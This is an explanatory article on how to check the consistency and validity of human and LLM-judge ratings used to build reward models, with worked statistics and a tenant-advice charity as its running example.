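The first check flatters people who guess. With only two replies to choose from, someone with no opinion will repeat their earlier choice half the time. Suppose a staff member has a firm preference on a share $s$ of the pairs and flips a mental coin on the rest. They will then agree with themselves on a share

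$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

of the repeated pairs. If they agree with themselves 80 percent of the time, $s$ is only 0.6, so they may have been guessing on two pairs in five.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone choosing at random but gives only a rough estimate of anyone else's consistency. A staff member who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate between about 58 and 92 percent. The charity would learn more by pooling the repeats from all its staff.

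A test of whether people repeat their ratings should change one thing at a time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, then rate some pairs again after a long delay with the replies in reverse order. The two ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. That is fairly stable, but when a rating changed, nobody could tell whether the delay or the new order was responsible.

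Tenants may change their minds between two ratings because an adviser has explained the notice rule. Under its definition, the charity expects this change and predicts that the later ratings will agree better with the reward model. So only repeat ratings made with the same information test stability.

### What repeated ratings have shown

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to near-identical cases. In 136 of those pairs, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then took the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and AI model were identical and sorted them by likely cause.

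| Likely cause | Cases | Share | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as confusion about the task | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
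| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 2% | An AI agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 percent of these 44 cases but less than 4 percent of the 683 pairs. The 57 percent doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for having scores that differed by 15 points or more. The true share could be higher than 4 percent, since 92 inconsistent pairs went unclassified and a person without an opinion can also give the same score twice.

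The researchers also classified the cases themselves, without asking the raters. They mostly called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no reason to have a preference about the content. This method nearly guaranteed that all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries would end up in that group, as they did. But someone who scored a greeting 10 and later 100 may have been bored or compared it with different replies each time. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort the borderline cases differently.

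To test the effect of rewording, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful a request to an AI is from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

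Two of the pairs show why the average matters as well as the spread.

| Pair of equivalent requests | Average harm rating, first version | Average harm rating, second version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. For the app, their inconsistencies cancelled out, so averaging enough people's ratings would give nearly the same answer for either wording. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more people would not remove that difference. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent. Also, nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so some of the 16.7 percent may be ordinary instability unrelated to wording.

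### Why dropping inconsistent raters can backfire

Discarding the ratings of inconsistent people is an obvious remedy, but in PluriHarms it would have shifted the results toward judging requests more harmful. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did, and removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters counted as less consistent if their ratings varied more within a topic, such as privacy, compared with their ratings in general. Someone who draws careful distinctions between privacy requests could look inconsistent by that measure, so the stricter raters weren't necessarily the better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves the resulting reward model.

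Discarding difficult items has a similar drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose between the same replies again after three days. Their choices were not very consistent when they had originally called one reply only "slightly better", so the paper tested models only on pairs where people had called one reply "much better". That gives a cleaner test, but the charity might lose the cases it needs. When the tenant already knows the notice rule, a staff member may well find the explanation only slightly better than the letter, and the rival accounts of help disagree about this case.

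Filtering can also make raters look more unanimous than they were. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of people's choices between AI replies, collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. The paper's explanation for such disagreement is that the task was too subjective or that people had missed something. Agreement measured in the remaining data will overstate how much the original raters agreed.

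### The consistent rater who means something else

Suppose a staff member always reads "helpful" as "informative". They will choose the same reply next month, and when the charity swaps the order of the replies. They will probably also choose it if the charity rewords the question, unless the new wording suggests another meaning. They can pass every consistency check because their opinion of how informative the replies are is stable. A colleague who reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" can pass the same checks.

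In an early project with crowd workers, Anthropic researchers deliberately left "helpful" undefined because they wanted to test training methods. They wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). In such data, raters can agree closely with their own earlier judgments under almost any mixture of meanings.

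The property that the charity needs is measurement invariance. Let $T$ be how well a reply does, in a rater's opinion, on the quality the charity means to measure. Let $G$ be the rater's group and $X$ the rating they give. Invariance requires

$$P(X \mid T, G) = P(X \mid T),$$

so that people with the same opinion give the same ratings whatever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in their opinions. Tenants and advisers could give different average ratings without breaking this condition, as long as they use the scale and the word in the same way.

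Since nobody can observe $T$, psychologists use a substitute. In a method called differential item functioning, they match people from different groups on their answers to other items, then check whether the matched people answer one particular item differently. The charity could match raters by their average score $S$ on 20 other replies and fit

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G,$$

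with $G$ equal to 1 for tenants and 0 for advisers. If $\beta_2$ is far from zero, the two groups treat this reply differently even after allowing for how generous each rater is. For example, suppose a reply reassures a frightened tenant but leaves out the notice rule. Among raters who average 3.5 out of 5 on the other replies, tenants give it 4.1 and advisers give it 2.4 (invented figures). The gap of 1.7 points can't come from tenants being more generous raters in general.

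If tenants read "helpful" differently on all 21 replies, the matching score will include the difference and may hide it. Comparing tenants with advisers will also miss a disagreement that divides both groups equally. Even a clear result doesn't establish the cause, because tenants and advisers might agree on what "helpful" means but disagree about how much to value reassurance.

Interviews can help explain why raters disagree. An interviewer asks some of the raters to put the question into their own words and talk through how they reached a score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people. If an adviser says "I was marking the legal content", the charity should rewrite its instructions. If both groups describe the same question and still disagree, new instructions won't help. People don't always know why they chose something, so the charity should treat their explanations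 as one more piece of evidence.

### Tracing disagreement to values

OpenAI researchers have tried collecting people's reasons on a larger scale. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each person up to 20 prompts where people's values were likely to matter. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt, then rated six possible criteria for a good reply from −10 (strongly "avoid this") to 10 (strongly "do this"). They could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

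The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the AI should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Two people who each held one of these views could rank the replies in opposite orders, even if both understood the question and answered carefully. A developer who had only the rankings couldn't distinguish this disagreement from noise.

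To test whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers ran a second study in which 982 people, 297 of them new, ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies scored differently on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about three quarters of its comparisons. Some of that improvement is expected, because combining rankings partly cancels out individual differences.

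The stated values explain some of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained. Participants rated the criteria after ranking the replies, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The six ready-made criteria could also have suggested reasons that participants would not have thought of themselves. Hitzig and colleagues released a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views among their participants. This version is easier to use for scoring but leaves out much of the disagreement.

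The charity could use this method for the rent letter by asking each staff member to rate the criterion "tells tenants about rights they didn't ask about" from −10 to 10. If one rates it 8, another rates it −3, and they choose opposite replies, they probably disagree about how far an adviser should go beyond a request, and the trustees will have to settle that. If both rate it 8 and still choose opposite replies, the charity should look for a careless rating or ask whether one of them thought the explanation was badly written.

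### How many raters to average

Once the charity is satisfied that its staff mean the same thing by "helpful", it can reduce the remaining noise by averaging several people's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variation in one person's ratings reflects differences between replies that all raters would pick up, and the remaining $1-\rho$ is independent noise. Averaging $k$ people keeps the shared part and divides the noise by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

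$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The formula also works backwards. HelpSteer2 is a widely used dataset of helpfulness ratings, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, report a reliability of 0.73 for the average of three of its raters. For one rater this implies

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_3}{3 - 2\rho_3} = \frac{0.73}{3 - 1.46} \approx 0.47.$$

More than half of the variation in a single rating is therefore noise, or at least not shared by other raters. Two supervisors rating the same employee agree more than this, with an average correlation of 0.65. At this lower level of agreement, a developer would need about ten raters per reply to reach a reliability of 0.9.

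The reliability estimate depends on which ratings it includes. Using other methods, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski get 0.62 and 0.78 for a single rater. The highest figure includes only the three ratings that HelpSteer2 kept for each reply. HelpSteer2, like its successor, keeps the three that agree most, so we should expect them to look reliable.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, so a shared preference for long replies counts as agreement rather than error.

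### Agreement by luck

For yes-or-no judgments, people often report the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. This can look impressive when one answer is much more common. Suppose two staff members each call 90 percent of replies helpful, and agree on 86 percent of them (invented figures). If they had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, or 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

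$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two hardly agree on which replies are unhelpful. If each had called half the replies helpful, the same 86 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. The charity should therefore report the mix of labels along with kappa.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how much the choice of statistic can matter for LLM judges. On the MT-Bench test, the best of its 21 judges matched human choices 85 percent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason, can't explain the whole gap. The test has three possible labels, and if all three are about equally common, chance agreement is one third and 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.77. The 85 percent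 figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. Anyone comparing the two statistics should first check that they cover the same cases.

### Where the variation comes from

Kappa and Spearman-Brown each treat everything that raters don't share as a single kind of error. Generalizability theory divides it by source. The sources, called facets, might be the rater, the day or the wording of the question. If every rater scores every reply, the reliability of an average over $n_r$ raters and $n_d$ days is

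$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}\times\text{rater}}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}\times\text{day}}}{n_d} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_r n_d}}.$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{reply}\times\text{rater}}$ is the variance due to different raters favouring different replies. Suppose the four variances are 0.50, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15. One rating then has a reliability of 0.50. Asking the same person on three days raises it to 0.58, and asking three people once each raises it to 0.71. With these invented figures, the charity should spend its money on more raters.

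A reliability study can estimate a source of variation only if it varies that source. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had an LLM judge mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu then computed KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that reflects how far the ten marks rise and fall together, and got 0.5223. The judge got 4.7 percent of the marks wrong, but a judge with no errors would have produced almost the same coefficient, 0.5231, so KR-20 did not measure the judge's reliability.

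In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient depended mostly on how much the answers varied in quality. With the judge's error rate fixed, it ranged from 0.01 when the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. If the charity's assistant improves until nearly all its replies are good, the staff's reliability will fall even if they judge as carefully as before, because there will be fewer real differences to detect.

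### LLM judges that repeat their mistakes

The charity might consider replacing its staff with an LLM judge, which is cheap and doesn't get tired. It may well do better than they do on the first of the four checks. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a language model each scored twice how much each section of 50 research papers contributed, and the model reproduced its own scores more closely than the people did. The paper warns that this doesn't make the model's scores more accurate.

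Norman and colleagues tested this by collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. They showed the judges the same pairs of replies several times and in both orders. A judge with no position preference should then choose the first reply half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of times a judge chose the first reply.

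Two judges had very high repeatability but strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, and a position bias of 0.192. One position therefore won about 69 percent of the time, whichever reply was in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The high reliability is not very surprising, because the judges ran at a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible. It also doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always chose the first reply would have a reliability of 1.

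Most of the judges did better. Position bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing a different model. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring any judge's position bias, repeatability and chance-corrected agreement with people before relying on it.

The charity can also remove much of a position bias by showing each pair of replies in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdict changes. This won't remove a preference for formal legal prose, because a reply's style is the same in either position. To detect a preference that its staff share with the judge, the charity will need a measure that doesn't depend on how a reply is written.

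## Comparing several traits measured by several methods

Suppose tenants and an LLM judge score the same 300 replies for helpfulness, and their scores correlate at 0.36 (an invented figure). The charity can't tell whether this agreement concerns helpfulness or would have appeared whatever quality it had asked about, because it measured only one. Tenants and language models are very different kinds of rater, which makes the agreement look mildly encouraging, but both might like polished prose or give high marks to any reply that agrees with the tenant.

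*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations between the scores. It treats every score as the result of both a trait and a method. For example, a tenant's rating of a reply's helpfulness depends on how helpful the reply is and on how tenants use rating scales, which would also affect their ratings of anything else. The variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance.

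Campbell and Fiske require evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it stays separate from measures of traits that are supposed to differ. Psychologists had usually rejected tests for lacking the first, but a test can also fail because it correlates too highly with measures of other traits. The classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which psychologists compared in 1936 with a test of general mental alertness. Three of its subtests, covering memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.33 with mental alertness subtests of a different format. The data therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

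### Nine scores for every reply

The charity measures three traits: helpfulness, accuracy and agreeableness. Agreeableness here means how far a reply goes along with what the tenant already thinks. The charity uses three methods to measure each trait: ratings from tenants, marks from experts using a rubric, and scores from an LLM judge, so each reply gets nine scores.

Suppose each score for trait $t$ by method $m$ is made up as follows (all the numbers are invented):

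$$X_{tm} = 0.6\,T_t + 0.6\,M_m + e_{tm}.$$

Here $T_t$ is how much of the trait the reply has, and $M_m$ is what the method adds to every score it gives that reply, such as users' general liking for it. Both have variance 1. The error $e_{tm}$ has variance 0.28, so each score has variance $0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1$. Any two traits correlate 0.3, and the methods are unrelated to the traits and to each other. The correlation between two scores then depends only on what they share:

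$$\text{same trait, different methods:}\quad 0.6^2 = 0.36,$$
$$\text{different traits, same method:}\quad 0.36 \times 0.3 + 0.36 \approx 0.47,$$
$$\text{different traits, different methods:}\quad 0.36 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11.$$

If the charity measured the same trait by the same method twice, the two scores would have a correlation of $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$, which is the reliability of each score. The table shows all these figures in a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix, where H is helpfulness, A is accuracy and G is agreeableness. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait are in bold.

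| | User H | User A | User G | Expert H | Expert A | Expert G | Judge H | Judge A | Judge G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User H | (0.72) | | | | | | | | |
| User A | 0.47 | (0.72) | | | | | | | |
| User G | 0.47 | 0.47 | (0.72) | | | | | | |
| Expert H | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.11 | (0.72) | | | | | |
| Expert A | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.47 | (0.72) | | | | |
| Expert G | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.47 | 0.47 | (0.72) | | | |
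| Judge H | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.11 | (0.72) | | |
| Judge A | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.47 | (0.72) | |
| Judge G | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.47 | 0.47 | (0.72) |

Campbell and Fiske call each part of the matrix that involves only one method a monomethod block. The charity's matrix has three, each with a triangle of 0.47s. A part that compares two methods is a heteromethod block. The bold figures across it form the validity diagonal, and the 0.11s on either side measure how far scores agree when they share neither trait nor method.

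### Four rules for reading the matrix

| Rule | The charity's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero | 0.36 | Pass |
| They should correlate more than scores that share neither trait nor method | 0.36 against 0.11 | Pass |
| They should correlate more than scores for different traits from the same method | 0.36 against 0.47 | Fail |
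| The traits should be related in the same pattern in every block | All 0.47 within methods, all 0.11 between them | Pass, but uninformative here |

Allowing for sampling error with 300 replies, the correlation of 0.36 could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.45, which is clearly above zero. The comparison with 0.11 is worth making, even though it may seem too easy, because Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this kind of comparison.

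The charity's scores fail the comparison with 0.47, because users' accuracy ratings predict their helpfulness ratings better than the experts' helpfulness marks do. The users' and experts' measures of helpfulness converge, but in this data two scores are more alike when they share a method than when they share a trait.

This happens even though trait and method each account for 36 percent of the variance, because scores from the same method also pick up the real relation between the traits. If traits account for a share $a$ of the variance, methods for a share $b$, and the traits correlate $\rho$, the scores pass only when

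$$b < a(1 - \rho).$$

With $\rho$ at 0.3, method variance has to be less than 70 percent of trait variance.

The rule about patterns is more useful when the correlations differ. Suppose helpfulness correlates most strongly with accuracy in the experts' marks but with agreeableness in the users' ratings. The two groups may then have different ideas of what makes a reply helpful, which the charity would want to know even if their helpfulness scores correlate well. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth guideline, that correlations between traits should be about equally high within each method. The charity's scores meet this guideline because all three methods are contaminated to the same degree.

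None of the rules would detect a judge that marks every reply one point too low, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the correlations unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that developers often replace purpose-built essay-scoring systems with LLM judges based on agreement statistics alone. It argues that a judge's severity, its stability, and its tendency to let one quality affect its scores for others matter more for uses such as student feedback. A charity that rejects all replies scoring below 3 out of 5 therefore has to compare average scores as well as correlations.

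### Removing noise leaves the method behind

Measurement error lowers correlations, so noise might explain the charity's results. To check, the charity can apply the correction for attenuation, which was also used for the Army's performance ratings. All its scores have a reliability of 0.72, so it divides every correlation by 0.72.

| What the two scores share | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
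| Trait only | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Method only | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The scores still fail after the correction because it removes only error that changes when someone repeats the measurement, and a method's influence stays the same. Even without noise, only half the variation in a helpfulness score would come from helpfulness. Within a single method, the corrected correlation between helpfulness and accuracy is 0.65, when the true figure is 0.3.

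### When two methods are really one

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Suppose the developer trains a reward model on the LLM judge's scores for all three traits, and the charity counts the reward model and the judge as two methods. The reward model has learned the judge's biases along with its accurate scoring, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

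Let $c$ be the correlation between the two methods' influences. It adds $0.36c$ to every correlation between the reward model's scores and the judge's. If $c$ is 0.5, the two methods' scores correlate $0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54$ for the same trait and 0.29 for different traits. The charity's scores would now pass the rule they failed, since 0.54 is higher than 0.47, although neither system has become better at measuring helpfulness. Any $c$ above about 0.3 is enough. The gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations across the two methods stays at 0.25, so Campbell and Fiske recommend judging validity by that gap rather than by the size of the validity diagonal.

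Changing the format doesn't necessarily make a new method either. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated two replies separately and then chose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the replies' helpfulness ratings. Since the same people had just rated the same replies, the correlation mostly shows that they were consistent.

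The same method effect can also influence both humans and language models without either having learned from the other. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a system using only the surface form of replies could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of this match may be legitimate, because careful writers often produce both good layout and good content. But an LLM judge could match many human votes by responding to the same surface features, so Chen and colleagues conclude that high agreement is not evidence of a valid evaluation.

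When complete independence is impossible, Campbell and Fiske suggest using people in different roles, different sources of data and different scoring procedures. After an adviser has explained the law to a tenant, the charity could ask the tenant by phone whether the advice was what they needed. To measure accuracy, an assistant could copy each legal claim in a reply onto a plain list, and an expert could mark the list without seeing the reply. Polished prose could then influence the LLM judge's score but not the expert's.

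More independent methods may not agree at all. Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations to investigate: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. If tenants' verdicts on helpfulness barely correlate with experts' marks, the two might be useful measures of different things that the charity's definition wrongly treats as one.

### Raters who explain more than the people they rate

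People's ratings of each other have long shown strong method variance. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which seemed far too high. He called this a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences ratings of particular qualities. But a high correlation alone can't prove a halo effect, since more intelligent teachers might actually have better voices. Campbell and Fiske point out that showing method variance clearly requires several methods as well as several traits.

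A 1956 study by Mayo compared peer ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures of the same two traits for 166 people. Rated intelligence correlated 0.46 with measured intelligence, but it also correlated 0.46 with measured effort. The two objective measures correlated only 0.10 with each other, while the two ratings correlated 0.66. The peers seem to have formed an overall impression to which both qualities contributed. Someone who saw only the correlation between rated and measured intelligence could have taken it as good evidence that people can judge how intelligent their peers are. The charity could make the same mistake if it looked only at how well helpfulness ratings predict some later measure of help.

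Leadership ratings did worse. Campbell asked naval officers and their subordinates to describe the officers' leadership on 11 variables. The two groups' ratings of the same variable correlated more strongly with each other than with the other group's ratings of different variables in only one case, and that correlation was just 0.29. The correlation between the two groups' ratings of the same variable never exceeded the correlations among one group's ratings of different variables.

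In 2000 Scullen, Mount and Goff measured how much ratings depend on the rater. They analysed two samples of more than 2,000 managers each, in which every manager was rated by themselves, two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. Individual raters' tendencies accounted for 62 percent of the variation in one sample and 53 percent in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21 and 25 percent. Some of the difference between raters may be legitimate, because a boss and a subordinate see different parts of a manager's work. But a company using one person's ratings would learn more about that rater's view than about the manager.

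Ratings can do better, as in Campbell and Fiske's analysis of 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated by themselves, by three teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by assessment staff. For 13 of the 22 traits, the validities were significantly higher than the correlations with other traits in every comparison between two of these groups. Assertiveness did especially well, with a correlation of 0.46 between trainees' own ratings and their teammates'. But these teammates knew the trainees much better than a rater knows a reply after reading it once.

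The way raters do the task also matters. In a 1954 study of 125 people, popularity and expansiveness (how much someone seems to like others) correlated 0.84 when observers of a group discussion rated both in one task. The correlation was 0.47 when group members judged each other in two separate tasks. The charity could therefore ask one group of raters to score only helpfulness and another only accuracy, so that no rater's general impression could affect both scores, though a preference shared by both groups still could.

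### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

The HelpSteer2 dataset, mentioned earlier for the reliability of its ratings, has human scores for helpfulness and four other attributes of each reply. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how the other four correlate with helpfulness, both in this dataset and in an earlier one called HelpSteer.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa) |
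|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The helpfulness and correctness scores share about 89 percent of their variation. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer replies are coherent, so helpfulness now depends more on factual correctness. That is plausible, but the first dataset used one annotator per reply and the second used at least three. Averaging several people's scores removes some noise, which could raise the correlation even if nobody's idea of helpfulness had changed.

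The correction for attenuation also gives reason to suspect that shared errors inflated the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Annotators agreed with each other at 0.79 on both attributes, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three annotators would have a reliability of about 0.92. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.94 by 0.92 gives a corrected correlation of 1.02, which is impossible. The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but each annotator rated all five attributes of a reply. Someone who misread the reply would probably have marked it wrongly on both helpfulness and correctness.

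Verbosity's correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness shows that annotators weren't simply giving longer replies higher marks for helpfulness. It is weaker evidence against a halo effect, because people who like a reply may well call it both helpful and correct but have no particular reason to call it verbose. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

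A developer who trains on these scores can't easily tell whether a reward model has learned helpfulness or correctness. For most replies this matters little. But an explanation of the notice rule is equally correct whether or not the tenant already knows the rule, and it is much more helpful when the tenant doesn't.

### Nineteen labelled scores from one model

Some reward models give a separate score for each quality, which seems to make them easier to check. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced one called ArmoRM, which has 19 such scores, or heads, for qualities including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. To produce these scores, the developers trained only the model's last layer, using ratings from eight datasets. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, ArmoRM turns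 the conversation into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each head computes its score as a weighted sum of those numbers. A second network uses the prompt to set how much each head counts towards the final score.

All 19 heads use the same hidden state, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are a single method. An independent audit found correlations above 0.7 for 25 of the 171 pairs of heads across 1,600 replies, including 0.94 for helpfulness and correctness. Weighted sums can correlate strongly if the underlying numbers rise and fall together, even when the weights are almost at right angles to each other, as they were for these heads.

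The audit also tested whether each head gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred, with 65 percent as the pass mark. Of the 19 heads, one passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, 17 passed on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2. These are the audit's results, in percent, for the five heads that match HelpSteer2's attributes.

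| Head | Anthropic's data | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in that attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

The contrast between 1 and 18 is exaggerated. Only one of these five heads reached 65 percent on the ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, so the audit can't have applied its own pass mark there. On Anthropic's data, three heads that failed scored between 57 and 61 percent, which is well above chance for 800 pairs. Still, the helpfulness head did much worse on Anthropic's data than on HelpSteer2. Anthropic's annotators chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A refusal can be less harmful without being helpful, so a head could measure helpfulness well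 and still predict many of their choices wrongly.

Predicting preferences is an even less suitable test for verbosity, because people may prefer the shorter reply. The last column gives a more informative test for each attribute, using pairs in which human ratings differed by at least two points on that attribute and by no more than one on the others. The verbosity head scored the more verbose reply higher in 95 percent of its pairs, so its label seems to be accurate. The complexity result is less certain because it comes from only 35 pairs.

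Helpfulness has weaker support. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head scored 67 percent, while four other heads scored 71 or 72. Differences that small could be due to chance, but a helpfulness head with good discriminant validity should have scored clearly higher than the others. A developer who increases the weight on this head to make replies more helpful will probably change several other qualities too.

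### Twenty-five models describe themselves

AI researchers have used these ideas for several years. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adapted reliability and validity from educational and psychological testing to automatic measures of text quality, and applied them to 16 measures of summary quality. Researchers have since had language models fill in questionnaires, which adds another method to compare.

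In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about how AI models behave, such as how readily they refuse requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models. Three LLM judges rated the replies on those traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

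| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated replies) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
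| Verbosity (unrequested extras such as disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately well, but the models' self-reports correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. For verbosity, those ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$. Correcting for attenuation raises the observed verbosity correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations are still between −0.18 and 0.26.

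The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual measures, but its results did not hold when the format changed. Contreras also gave the models short scenarios with four possible responses, written to cover the same behaviours as the direct statements. The average correlation between the two formats was −0.07, so a model that scored as verbose on one might score as terse on the other. A developer who used only one format could have mistaken an effect of the format for a trait.

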